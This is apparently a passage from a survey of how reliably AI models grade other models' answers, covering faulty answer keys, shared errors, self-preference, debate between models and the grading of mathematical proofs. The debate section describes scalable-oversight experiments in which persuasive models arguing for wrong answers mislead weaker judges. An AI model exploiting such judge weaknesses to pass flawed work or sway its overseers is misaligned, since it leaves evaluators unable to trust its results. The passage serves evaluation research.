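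The judge was Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, so a current model might do considerably better. People also find five labels harder to apply than two. Still, the two-label result is far below what judges achieve on whole-number answers, and the judge was grading short answers to school science questions.

Deng and colleagues then tried passing doubtful answers to a person. They ran the judge ten times on each answer and kept its verdict only if enough of the runs agreed. On the two-label task, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% reduced the share of answers the judge marked from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised its accuracy on them from 77.4% to 81.1%. The judge had therefore been right on only about 52% of the additional answers it passed on, which is close to guessing, so disagreement between runs did identify answers it could not mark reliably. But the 95% threshold required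 all ten runs to agree, and these unanimous verdicts were still wrong almost one time in five. On the five-label task, the strictest setting sent nearly half the answers to a person and raised accuracy on the rest to only 64.1%.

Some benchmarks collect partial marks and then convert them to two labels. In *RUMBA*, Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI assistants remember long conversations. A judge marked each answer from 0 to 3, and they counted 2 and 3 as correct and 0 and 1 as incorrect. Partly correct answers are likely to get a 1 or a 2, so the judge's choice between those two marks decides whether they count as correct. The researchers also used different judges for Russian and English, which they acknowledge may explain some of the difference between the languages. One memory system scored 68% in Russian and 56% in English, but the scores don't show how much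 of that gap comes from the judges.

Long answers leave even more to the marker's discretion, as the poor results of Dev and colleagues' judges on school essays suggest.

### Correct answers that are missing from the key

So far, a verdict has mostly counted as right if it agreed with a person marking against the same key. Feng and colleagues instead had people look up whether each answer was factually correct. On 624 trivia answers, a judge that saw only the key accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the key was incomplete. A more capable judge would not help much with these errors, because a judge told to compare each answer with the key has to reject correct answers that the key leaves out.

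Their remedy, FactForm, gives the judge facts from outside the key. For each question, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a program keeps about 4,000 characters of the most relevant text. The model then condenses this text into a short note, or returns nothing if the text doesn't settle the question. It does this without seeing the answer being judged, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards text that seems to support it.

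The judge fills in a form about the answer, and a program converts the form into a score:

- An answer that matches a reference gets 1, whatever the note contains, because matches are rarely wrong.
- If the answer differs from the references, it gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge relies on its own knowledge. The answer gets 0.75 if the judge thinks it is correct, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0 if it thinks the answer is wrong.

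When the note doesn't cover the case, an answer that is less precise than the reference gets 0.85, and one that is only partly complete gets 0.6. A false statement about what was asked cuts any of these scores to a quarter of its value. The result makes up 90% of the final score, and the other 10% is the judge's estimated probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

Feng and colleagues designed the form using the 624 answers and tested it on new ones. The ordinary judge, which returned only correct or incorrect, had withheld an average of 0.198 points from each correct answer. FactForm reduced this to 0.082, but the average credit for wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073.

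Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the answers are correct. If the error rates stayed the same, a system that was right 70% of the time would score about 57% with the ordinary judge and 66% with FactForm, which is much closer. But if fewer than about 28% of the answers were correct, FactForm would make more errors in total than the ordinary judge, because it would mark so many wrong answers as correct. The method also needs questions that can be answered from an encyclopedia, so it suits trivia but not new calculations in physics.

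### Keys that are wrong

Reference answers can often be wrong, even when specialists write them. The cleanest measurement in the audit by Ansari and colleagues comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. Physicists reviewed every question, regardless of how the models had answered, and found that 30 had a fault in the question or its reference answer. They repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same judge, GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs may make a question a little easier by adding an assumption the original left out, but most of the 26-point rise probably comes from removing the faults.

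Physicists also reviewed 56 questions from another expert-written benchmark, CritPt, and found faults in 21. Of 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed only the 98 on which the judge had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and found faults in 86. That is 43% of the 202, and the true figure may be higher because they didn't review the rest. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of the same exam by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong.

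Some of the faults are simple. One reference solution in Humanity's Last Exam has the right algebra but an error in the final arithmetic, where the result should be 2 − √2. A question in another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, is how long an electron took to travel from its source to a detector. The options are 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but the question contains no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered that there was not enough information, but the answer in the key is 33 nanoseconds.

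The reviewers' verdicts are not certain either. On the four benchmarks where they looked only at rejected answers, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the checker was at fault. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault, so the main finding is fairly secure. However, the reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them agree more often.

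Experts also make mistakes in solutions to their own problems. One author of the theoretical physics benchmark by Chandra and colleagues recalls that GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high 80s per cent. After contributors corrected their solutions, its score rose to 98%, with one mistake left. At least five of the 50 original solutions, or 10%, had therefore been wrong. The benchmark compared numbers, so a judge's misreading can't explain the rise.

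Even the last mistake is debatable. The problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. No model solved the problem, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the expected solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

The experts rechecked their solutions because Astra had disagreed with them. If Astra and an expert had both reached the same wrong number, this check would have missed the error. That is unlikely when the two calculations are independent, but more likely if both relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper.

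### Why the key matters more as systems improve

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them, spread evenly across easy and hard questions. The judge compares answers with the key perfectly, so it marks every correct answer to those 30 questions wrong. Suppose also that no system gives the same wrong answer as the key. The table shows the effect on systems of different ability.

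| Answers that are really correct | Score | Answers marked wrong | Of these, really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.2% | 418 | 18 (4%) |
| 90% | 87.3% | 127 | 27 (21%) |
| 98% | 95.1% | 49 | 29 (60%) |
| 99% | 96.0% | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| 100% | 97.0% | 30 | 30 (100%) |

Almost all of the weakest system's rejected answers are real mistakes, and a developer can learn from reading them, but most of the rejected answers from the system that is right 98% of the time are correct. Improvement is also harder to see at that level. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of real mistakes, from 20 to 10, but rejections fall only from 49 to 40. A system can score above 97% only by reproducing some of the key's errors, which could happen if the key was in its training data.

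In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the faults were common enough to hide differences between leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 all scored 47% before the audit. On the questions that Ansari and colleagues kept, they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%. The audit probably favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because the physicists reviewed only questions that it had failed, so they could remove only those.

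CMT-Benchmark avoids this problem because the physicists reviewed all of its questions. On this benchmark, the faults had exaggerated the differences between the models. Before the corrections, Kimi K3 scored 61.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.0% and Fable 5 53.5%. Afterwards they scored 84.2%, 87.2% and 85.2%, so Kimi K3 went from first to last of the three. With only about 50 questions, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance, but Fable 5's apparent deficit of 8 points almost disappeared.

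## Can a judge recognise a correct answer that it could not produce itself?

A judge without a reference answer must rely on its own abilities, and the questions that best separate leading models are ones many models get wrong. The usual argument for trusting the judge anyway is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

A judge can, for example, check a factorisation that it could not have found itself. Suppose a question asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, because the smallest one that works is 83. Checking the answer "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. The gap widens for larger numbers, because the multiplication gets only a little longer while the list of primes to try grows very fast.

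If a judge has no information about the 2022 match between the Netherlands and Argentina, it has almost no way to check the response "Wout Weghorst" to the question of which Dutch player scored from open play. It may be able to confirm that Weghorst is a Dutch forward, but so are some of his teammates.

Whether a judge can recognise a correct answer that it could not produce depends on whether the question and answer together contain enough to test the answer. The subject alone doesn't determine this. For example, 8,053 is prime, but if a response only says so, the judge must do 24 divisions to check it, which is as much work as answering the question.

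Many answers fall in between. A worked solution lets the judge check one step at a time, but it can also mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, for example, was misled into approving wrong solutions to maths problems.

### Solving and judging the same problems

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested models on both solving problems and judging answers to them. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones, which gave them 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to favour the correct answer consistently. The table compares four models' scores as judges with their scores at solving the problems.

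| Model | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

All four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, and all four were worse at judging programs than at writing them. There were only 42 programming pairs, but the gaps are large. One likely reason is that a program can look right and still fail on a single unusual input. A judge has to find that flaw by reading the code, while a model can write a correct program without having to find flaws in someone else's.

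Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's performance as barely better than guessing. They counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, and a judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the correct answer in both orders for only 25% of the pairs.

The same scoring rule gives an advantage to reward models, which are judges trained to give each answer a numerical score. The order of the answers doesn't affect these scores, so random scores would be right 50% of the time. The best reward model tested, built on a model with 27 billion parameters, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64%. On programming, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%. Training did help, though. One reward model scored 62%, while Llama 3.1 8B, the small model it was built on, scored 41% as an ordinary judge.

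Scores on JudgeBench have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 81% in early 2025. In the 2026 comparison by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, which corresponds to about 94% agreement. The two studies used different methods (GPT-4o scored ten points higher in the later one), but this difference can't account for most of the rise.

These scores don't show that current judges can recognise answers they couldn't produce. The pairs come from questions that were difficult for GPT-4o in 2024, and today's models can probably solve most of them. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. A fair test of a current model would need pairs built from its own inconsistent answers.

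### What happens on the questions a judge gets wrong

Overall scores like these can't show whether a model judges badly on the same questions it answers wrongly. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked this question by question. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and worked with financial analysts to write 160 more about business and finance. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models also acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

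The judges had either no reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between three of the judges and the human markers.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
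| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Without a human reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. The base rate is probably lower on the harder questions, so comparing a judge's two rows is risky. Comparisons along a row are safer because they cover the same answers. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, a human reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81, a large improvement even with a wide margin of error on both figures.

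The study favours judges with the human reference in one way. The markers used the same reference and were told to treat it as correct, even if they spotted an error. They also had to reject a response if its final answer matched the reference but its intermediate steps did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the judge and the markers following the same document. However, experts had verified each finance reference at least twice, so following it should usually have led to the right verdict.

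A good reference mattered more than a stronger judge. Across all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 when given human references. GPT-4o reached 0.52 when it used its own answers as references and 0.47 with no references.

In an earlier version of the analysis, Krumdick and colleagues looked only at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. When judges used GPT-4o's answers as references, after people had confirmed them, they did about as well as with human-written references (kappa of 0.61 against 0.69, a difference that could be chance). With deliberately wrong references, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 that judges reached without a reference.

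A model's reference answers can therefore mislead a judge if nobody has checked them. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. One of these was for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 made a sign error, got an area of zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

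All of these judges date from 2024. A current model would probably answer most of the finance questions correctly, so its verdicts would be unreliable on fewer of them. But those questions matter most when a developer wants to know whether a new model is better than the judge.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that gets a question wrong may still reject another model's wrong answer, since there are usually many possible wrong answers. It would reject most of them if models made their mistakes independently, but models often make the same mistake.

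*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, which covers 349 models and mostly has ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

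Comparing the models with random picking inflates the result, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key also inflate it. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake, and good models will do this more often than bad ones. This might partly explain why the study found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Even so, faulty keys are unlikely to explain an agreement rate of 60% among models that were often much weaker than today's.

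The effect on scores can be strange. Suppose a judge answers every question itself, is right 80% of the time, and accepts only answers that match its own. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose also that the better of any two models correctly answers every question the other does. The table shows how the judge rules on each model's answers to 100 questions.

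| Model's true accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 12 | 72% |
| 80% | 80 | 12 | 92% |
| 90% | 80 | 6 | 86% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80% |

The model that is always right scores lower than the one that is right 80% of the time, because it loses marks on every question the judge got wrong. The example is extreme, since real models' answers don't overlap this neatly, but Kim and colleagues found the same tendency when they used leading models' answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

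That experiment compared answers, and the judges read no reasoning. A judge that reads a full solution might notice its own mistake, which would weaken the effect. It might also find a familiar mistake convincing.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models from two companies, which are cheaper and faster at marking work against a rubric. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Even when set to high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. Similar training, unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, but the data are not enough to separate these causes.

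### Favouritism or shared ignorance

Researchers have also worried that judges favour their own answers, which they call self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are better.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 mostly open-ended questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally rated one from another model, seeing the pair in both orders.

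The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, made by the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

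Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a style or length, although they present it as a way to do so. As they define it, each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that always made consistent choices would therefore have a baseline of exactly 50%, whatever style it preferred. If it preferred short answers and also wrote short answers, it would seem to favour itself even if it couldn't recognise its own work.

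The equal scores are uncertain too, because they come from two AI judges. In a check on hard cases, human groupings agreed with these judges about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equal. The study gives good evidence that many judges treat their own answers differently from other models' answers, but weak evidence about why.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead used independent judgments of quality to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. All the models it tested showed some self-preference, but larger ones showed less. When Qwen2.5-72B scored its own answers highly, for example, the answers may have been better. This is more encouraging than what Yang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

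When a question has a right answer, favouritism and shared ignorance predict different behaviour. Suppose a judge calculates a sum as 14 when the correct answer is 15. Ignorance would lead it to accept 14 from any model, whereas favouritism would lead it to accept 14 more readily from itself than from others.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own as the reference, and a human reference reduced it. This suggests that not knowing the correct answer was an important cause, because the reference supplied that knowledge without hiding who wrote the answer being judged. Favouritism may still have contributed, since a clear reference also leaves less room for it.

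The usual remedy is to choose a judge from another company, which may prevent favouritism but does much less about shared ignorance. On the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, average agreement on wrong answers was 60% and 42%, and coming from the same company was associated with only 2 to 7 percentage points more. Similar mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can achieve.

### Letting two models argue

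If a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, two stronger models could argue for different answers and let the judge decide. This method is called debate. It assumes that each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, and that following an argument is easier than producing it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Over three rounds, each debater argued for its assigned answer and could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers tried consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked questions.

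| Judge's source of help | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

Human judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultations with a single adviser. AI judges were wrong 52% of the time with no help, barely less often with a single adviser, and 24% of the time with debate. Debate still left room for improvement, since GPT-4 Turbo was wrong only 7.5% of the time when it could read the story itself.

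The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Without an opponent, a model arguing for the wrong answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness.

Debate worked here partly because it let the judge check part of an answer that it otherwise could not check. The judge did not know what happened in the story, but it could trust that a marked quotation was genuine and consider whether it supported the claim. Quotations helped because the judge lacked information rather than ability. They will not much help a judge that can read every line of a mathematical argument but cannot understand it.

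Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this limit in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges and adding tasks in maths, programming and logic. Debate again did better than consultancy when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed on the other tasks. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy by less than in earlier work.

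Debate among the judges themselves has done worse. ChatEval, a system in which several language models discuss two answers before choosing one, scored 34% on JudgeBench, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 51%. Unlike the debaters in Khan and colleagues' design, ChatEval's models discuss a verdict without having opposing answers to defend.

Shared mistakes are a further problem for debate outside an experiment. Khan and colleagues always gave one debater the correct answer to defend, which is impossible when nobody knows the correct answer. If the two positions instead come from models with the same misconception, the judge may never see the correct answer.

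## Can AI models grade mathematical proofs?

A proof written in ordinary language sets out every step, so a judge could in principle check it without knowing the result beforehand. In practice, AI graders do much worse on proofs than on final answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) tested AI graders on both, using problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the reference answers, made only 9 errors in grading 800 short answers. The proof test, IMO-GradingBench, used 1,000 AI-written solutions that experts had marked from 0 to 7. Models had to classify each solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, without a reference solution. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

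Proofs are harder to judge because one false step can ruin the whole argument, and a false step may read just like a sound one. In a problem about polynomials from the 2025 US olympiad, the standard proof reaches two equations, rb + c = 0 and sb + c = 0, and concludes that b and c are both zero. This follows only if r and s are different numbers. If both are 2, for example, then b = 1 and c = −2 also works. The problem rules out repeated roots, so r and s do differ, but a proof that omits this reason loses one mark out of seven under the scheme used in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). If the problem had allowed repeated roots, the same step would have been false and the proof would have failed.

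A grader also has to notice what a proof leaves out. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes sample instructions that tell the model to fail a proof if it misses a case, uses a theorem without checking its conditions, or proves something other than what the question asked.

### What a marking scheme adds

The two results above are not quite comparable, because the short-answer grader had a reference and the proof graders did not. Ma and colleagues measured how much such help matters. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions by three AI models, which five experts marked from 0 to 7. The researchers then had six models mark the same solutions with different materials. The table shows how many marks three of these models differed from the experts by, on average.

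| Material given with the problem and the proof | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and of these three models, only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. Without either, o3 failed to grade proofs by how far they had got. It gave weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 marks) an average of 1.7 marks too many, and it gave good proofs 0.8 marks less than it did with these materials.

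The experts had used the same marking schemes, so some of the improvement may come from the grader knowing how they divided up the marks rather than from judging the mathematics better. When Ma and colleagues instead gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its marks were further from the experts'.

Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks that o3 gave using both materials. It came within one mark of the experts on 77.7% of solutions. When two or more experts marked the same solution, they were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader's worst errors included giving credit to proofs with a false central claim because they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods. It also took marks off otherwise correct proofs for early slips, or for leaving out small justifications that the experts didn't need.

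A newer test had similar results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems, which gave them 48 solutions to mark. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts scored 0.76 against each other. Every model scored below 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. Even with both, Kimi K2.5 was about two marks too generous on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was more than half a mark too strict.

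Graders look much better when researchers compare average scores instead of grades on individual proofs. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines and had it grade 14 models on two sets of 30 problems. Its average scores for the models had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on one set and 0.93 on the other. Averaging over 30 problems lets generous and harsh errors cancel, and being equally generous to every model doesn't lower a grader's correlation. The 14 models also differed enormously in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

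As with trivia, a grader can compare models well even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. It can also help to choose between proofs. The proofs ProofGrader picked from 16 attempts at each of 29 problems averaged 4.14 marks from experts. The best attempts averaged 4.62, and those picked by a grader that could only return "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

### Too lenient, but not everywhere

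Competition problems come with official solutions and a long tradition of marking. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead covers university mathematics, with 272 problems from ten subjects. Five AI models attempted each problem, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass, which allowed for small faults of presentation, and 67.7% of the proofs passed.

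Seven models then judged the same proofs using the experts' rubric. The table shows three of these models. The figures in the last two columns follow from the judges' overall pass rates.

| Judge | Flawed proofs that it passed | Sound proofs that it failed | Share of its passes that were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

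GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Judges grading short answers with an answer key mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers.

The judges were most generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Claude Opus 4.5's were up to 0.18 too high. In complex analysis, some were harsher than the experts (by 0.15 for Grok 4). Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in this subject accept routine steps that the judges penalize for missing detail. The mix of proofs may also explain part of the difference. Many of the combinatorics proofs were flawed, so judges had many chances to be too lenient, whereas most of the complex analysis proofs were sound, so errors in grading them would almost always be too harsh.

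Fluent presentation seems to explain only a little of the leniency. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Changing the instructions also made little difference. When a second rubric told the judges to penalise advanced theorems used without proof, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts marked only by the first rubric, so the comparison can't show which rubric is better, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro largely kept to its own standard.

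### The Ramanujan Challenge

Research mathematics has no official solutions to compare with, unless someone has proved a result and not published it. A group based at the Technion in Israel did this for the Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026. The challenge consisted of eight number theory problems with unpublished proofs and two open conjectures. The first problem asks for a proof that a given continued fraction equals 6/(3 − π). A computer can confirm the formula to many decimal places, so the graders only had to judge whether the argument proved it.

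Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, report receiving 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Most or all of this material was AI-generated to some extent. They set aside conjectures, superseded versions and submissions that addressed no specific problem, which left 137. Mathematicians judged 54 of the written proofs correct and 30 partial, and found major issues in the other 53. They graded the accompanying code separately. Some was ordinary computer algebra and some was formal proof in Lean, which a program can check. The code established the whole result in only 25 of the 120 submissions that included it.

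Three AI models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then chose from the same three labels, once on their own and once with a multi-step pipeline. In the pipeline, scripts first run the code and record whether it works. The model then summarises the written proof and the code separately, lists the problems in each, and compares the two summaries. Finally, it gives its verdict with access to these notes. The spending limit per verdict was the same with and without the pipeline. The table combines the three models' verdicts.

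| | Proofs, model alone | Proofs, with pipeline | Code, model alone | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label as the experts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| More lenient than the experts | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Stricter than the experts | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |

On written proofs, the models agreed with the experts much more often than a program that always returned the most common label, which would have agreed 39.4% of the time. On code, always answering "partial", the most common label, would have matched the experts 54.2% of the time, exactly as often as the models did. The models' kappa of 0.26 on code shows that they still agreed with the experts more than would be expected by chance.

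The pipeline raised agreement on code for all three models, with the largest gain for Haiku, from 59.2% to 71.7%. Sorani and colleagues didn't test the steps separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

On written proofs, the pipeline only made the models stricter. Without it, they labelled about 12% of the flawed proofs correct and gave 28% of the correct ones a lower label. With it, the figures were 8% and 36%. Each model agreed with the experts on three to five fewer of the 137 proofs with the pipeline than without it. That drop is too small to show that the pipeline did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

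None of the three graders was its maker's strongest model. The published data include verdicts from the larger Claude Opus 5, but Sorani and colleagues did not analyse them. A stronger model might have done better, since Sonnet agreed with the experts on 73.7% of proofs and Luna on only 59.1%. However, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched frontier models on pass/fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost.

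The expert verdicts are also not fully independent of AI. Reviewers had summaries by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used OpenAI's Codex to help check details. They still evaluated the proofs and code in full, but an error that all the AI systems tended to overlook would have been easier for them to miss too. A grader that missed the same error would then be marked correct for agreeing with a wrong label. Each part of a submission also had only one reviewer, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed, and it is hard to say how far 66% falls short of a human standard.

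### The strongest models of late 2026

For the newest models, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft in twelve independent rounds and found no errors. A checker called OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places in the proof and suggested a fix.

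OSVerify divides a referee's work between two AI agents. One goes through the proof piece by piece and flags possible errors, and the other decides whether each is unfounded, minor or substantial. The idea is that confirming an error is easier than finding it. Liu reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that the company's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions survived correction.

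These cases show that a proof can be flawed even after several clean reports from leading models. They don't show how often this happens, because Liu, who worked on some of these systems, selected the cases and gives no count of false alarms. The controlled tests of OSVerify used deliberately weak models. On one set of research-level proofs, OSVerify rejected 58% of the flawed ones while rejecting no more than 5% of the sound ones. Under the same limit, a majority vote of 16 ordinary verdicts rejected 36% of the flawed proofs, and a single verdict could meet the limit only by accepting every proof. The set contained 35 sound proofs, so the limit allowed only one false rejection, and a different verdict on one or two proofs could change these results noticeably.

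*SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real mistakes that human reviewers had found, using 17 flawed proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine-learning conference and 13 proofs that reviewers had described as correct. The model was prompted to assume that every proof has some problem and to rate how serious the worst one was, from 0 to 10. It scored 12 of the flawed proofs and 2 of the others 5 or higher. A score in that range is a useful warning sign, but relying on it would have missed 5 of the 17 flawed proofs.

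When a strong model reports an error, it is often right. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms caused by a comparison with an older proof. That proof covered an extra case that the statement to be proved didn't require, and the judge treated the absence of that case as a gap.

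### How reliable are human referees?

People mark proofs fairly consistently when they have a marking scheme and enough time. Ospanov and colleagues also cite about 90% agreement between human markers who only have to decide whether a competition proof is right or wrong. AI graders have not yet reached that level of agreement.

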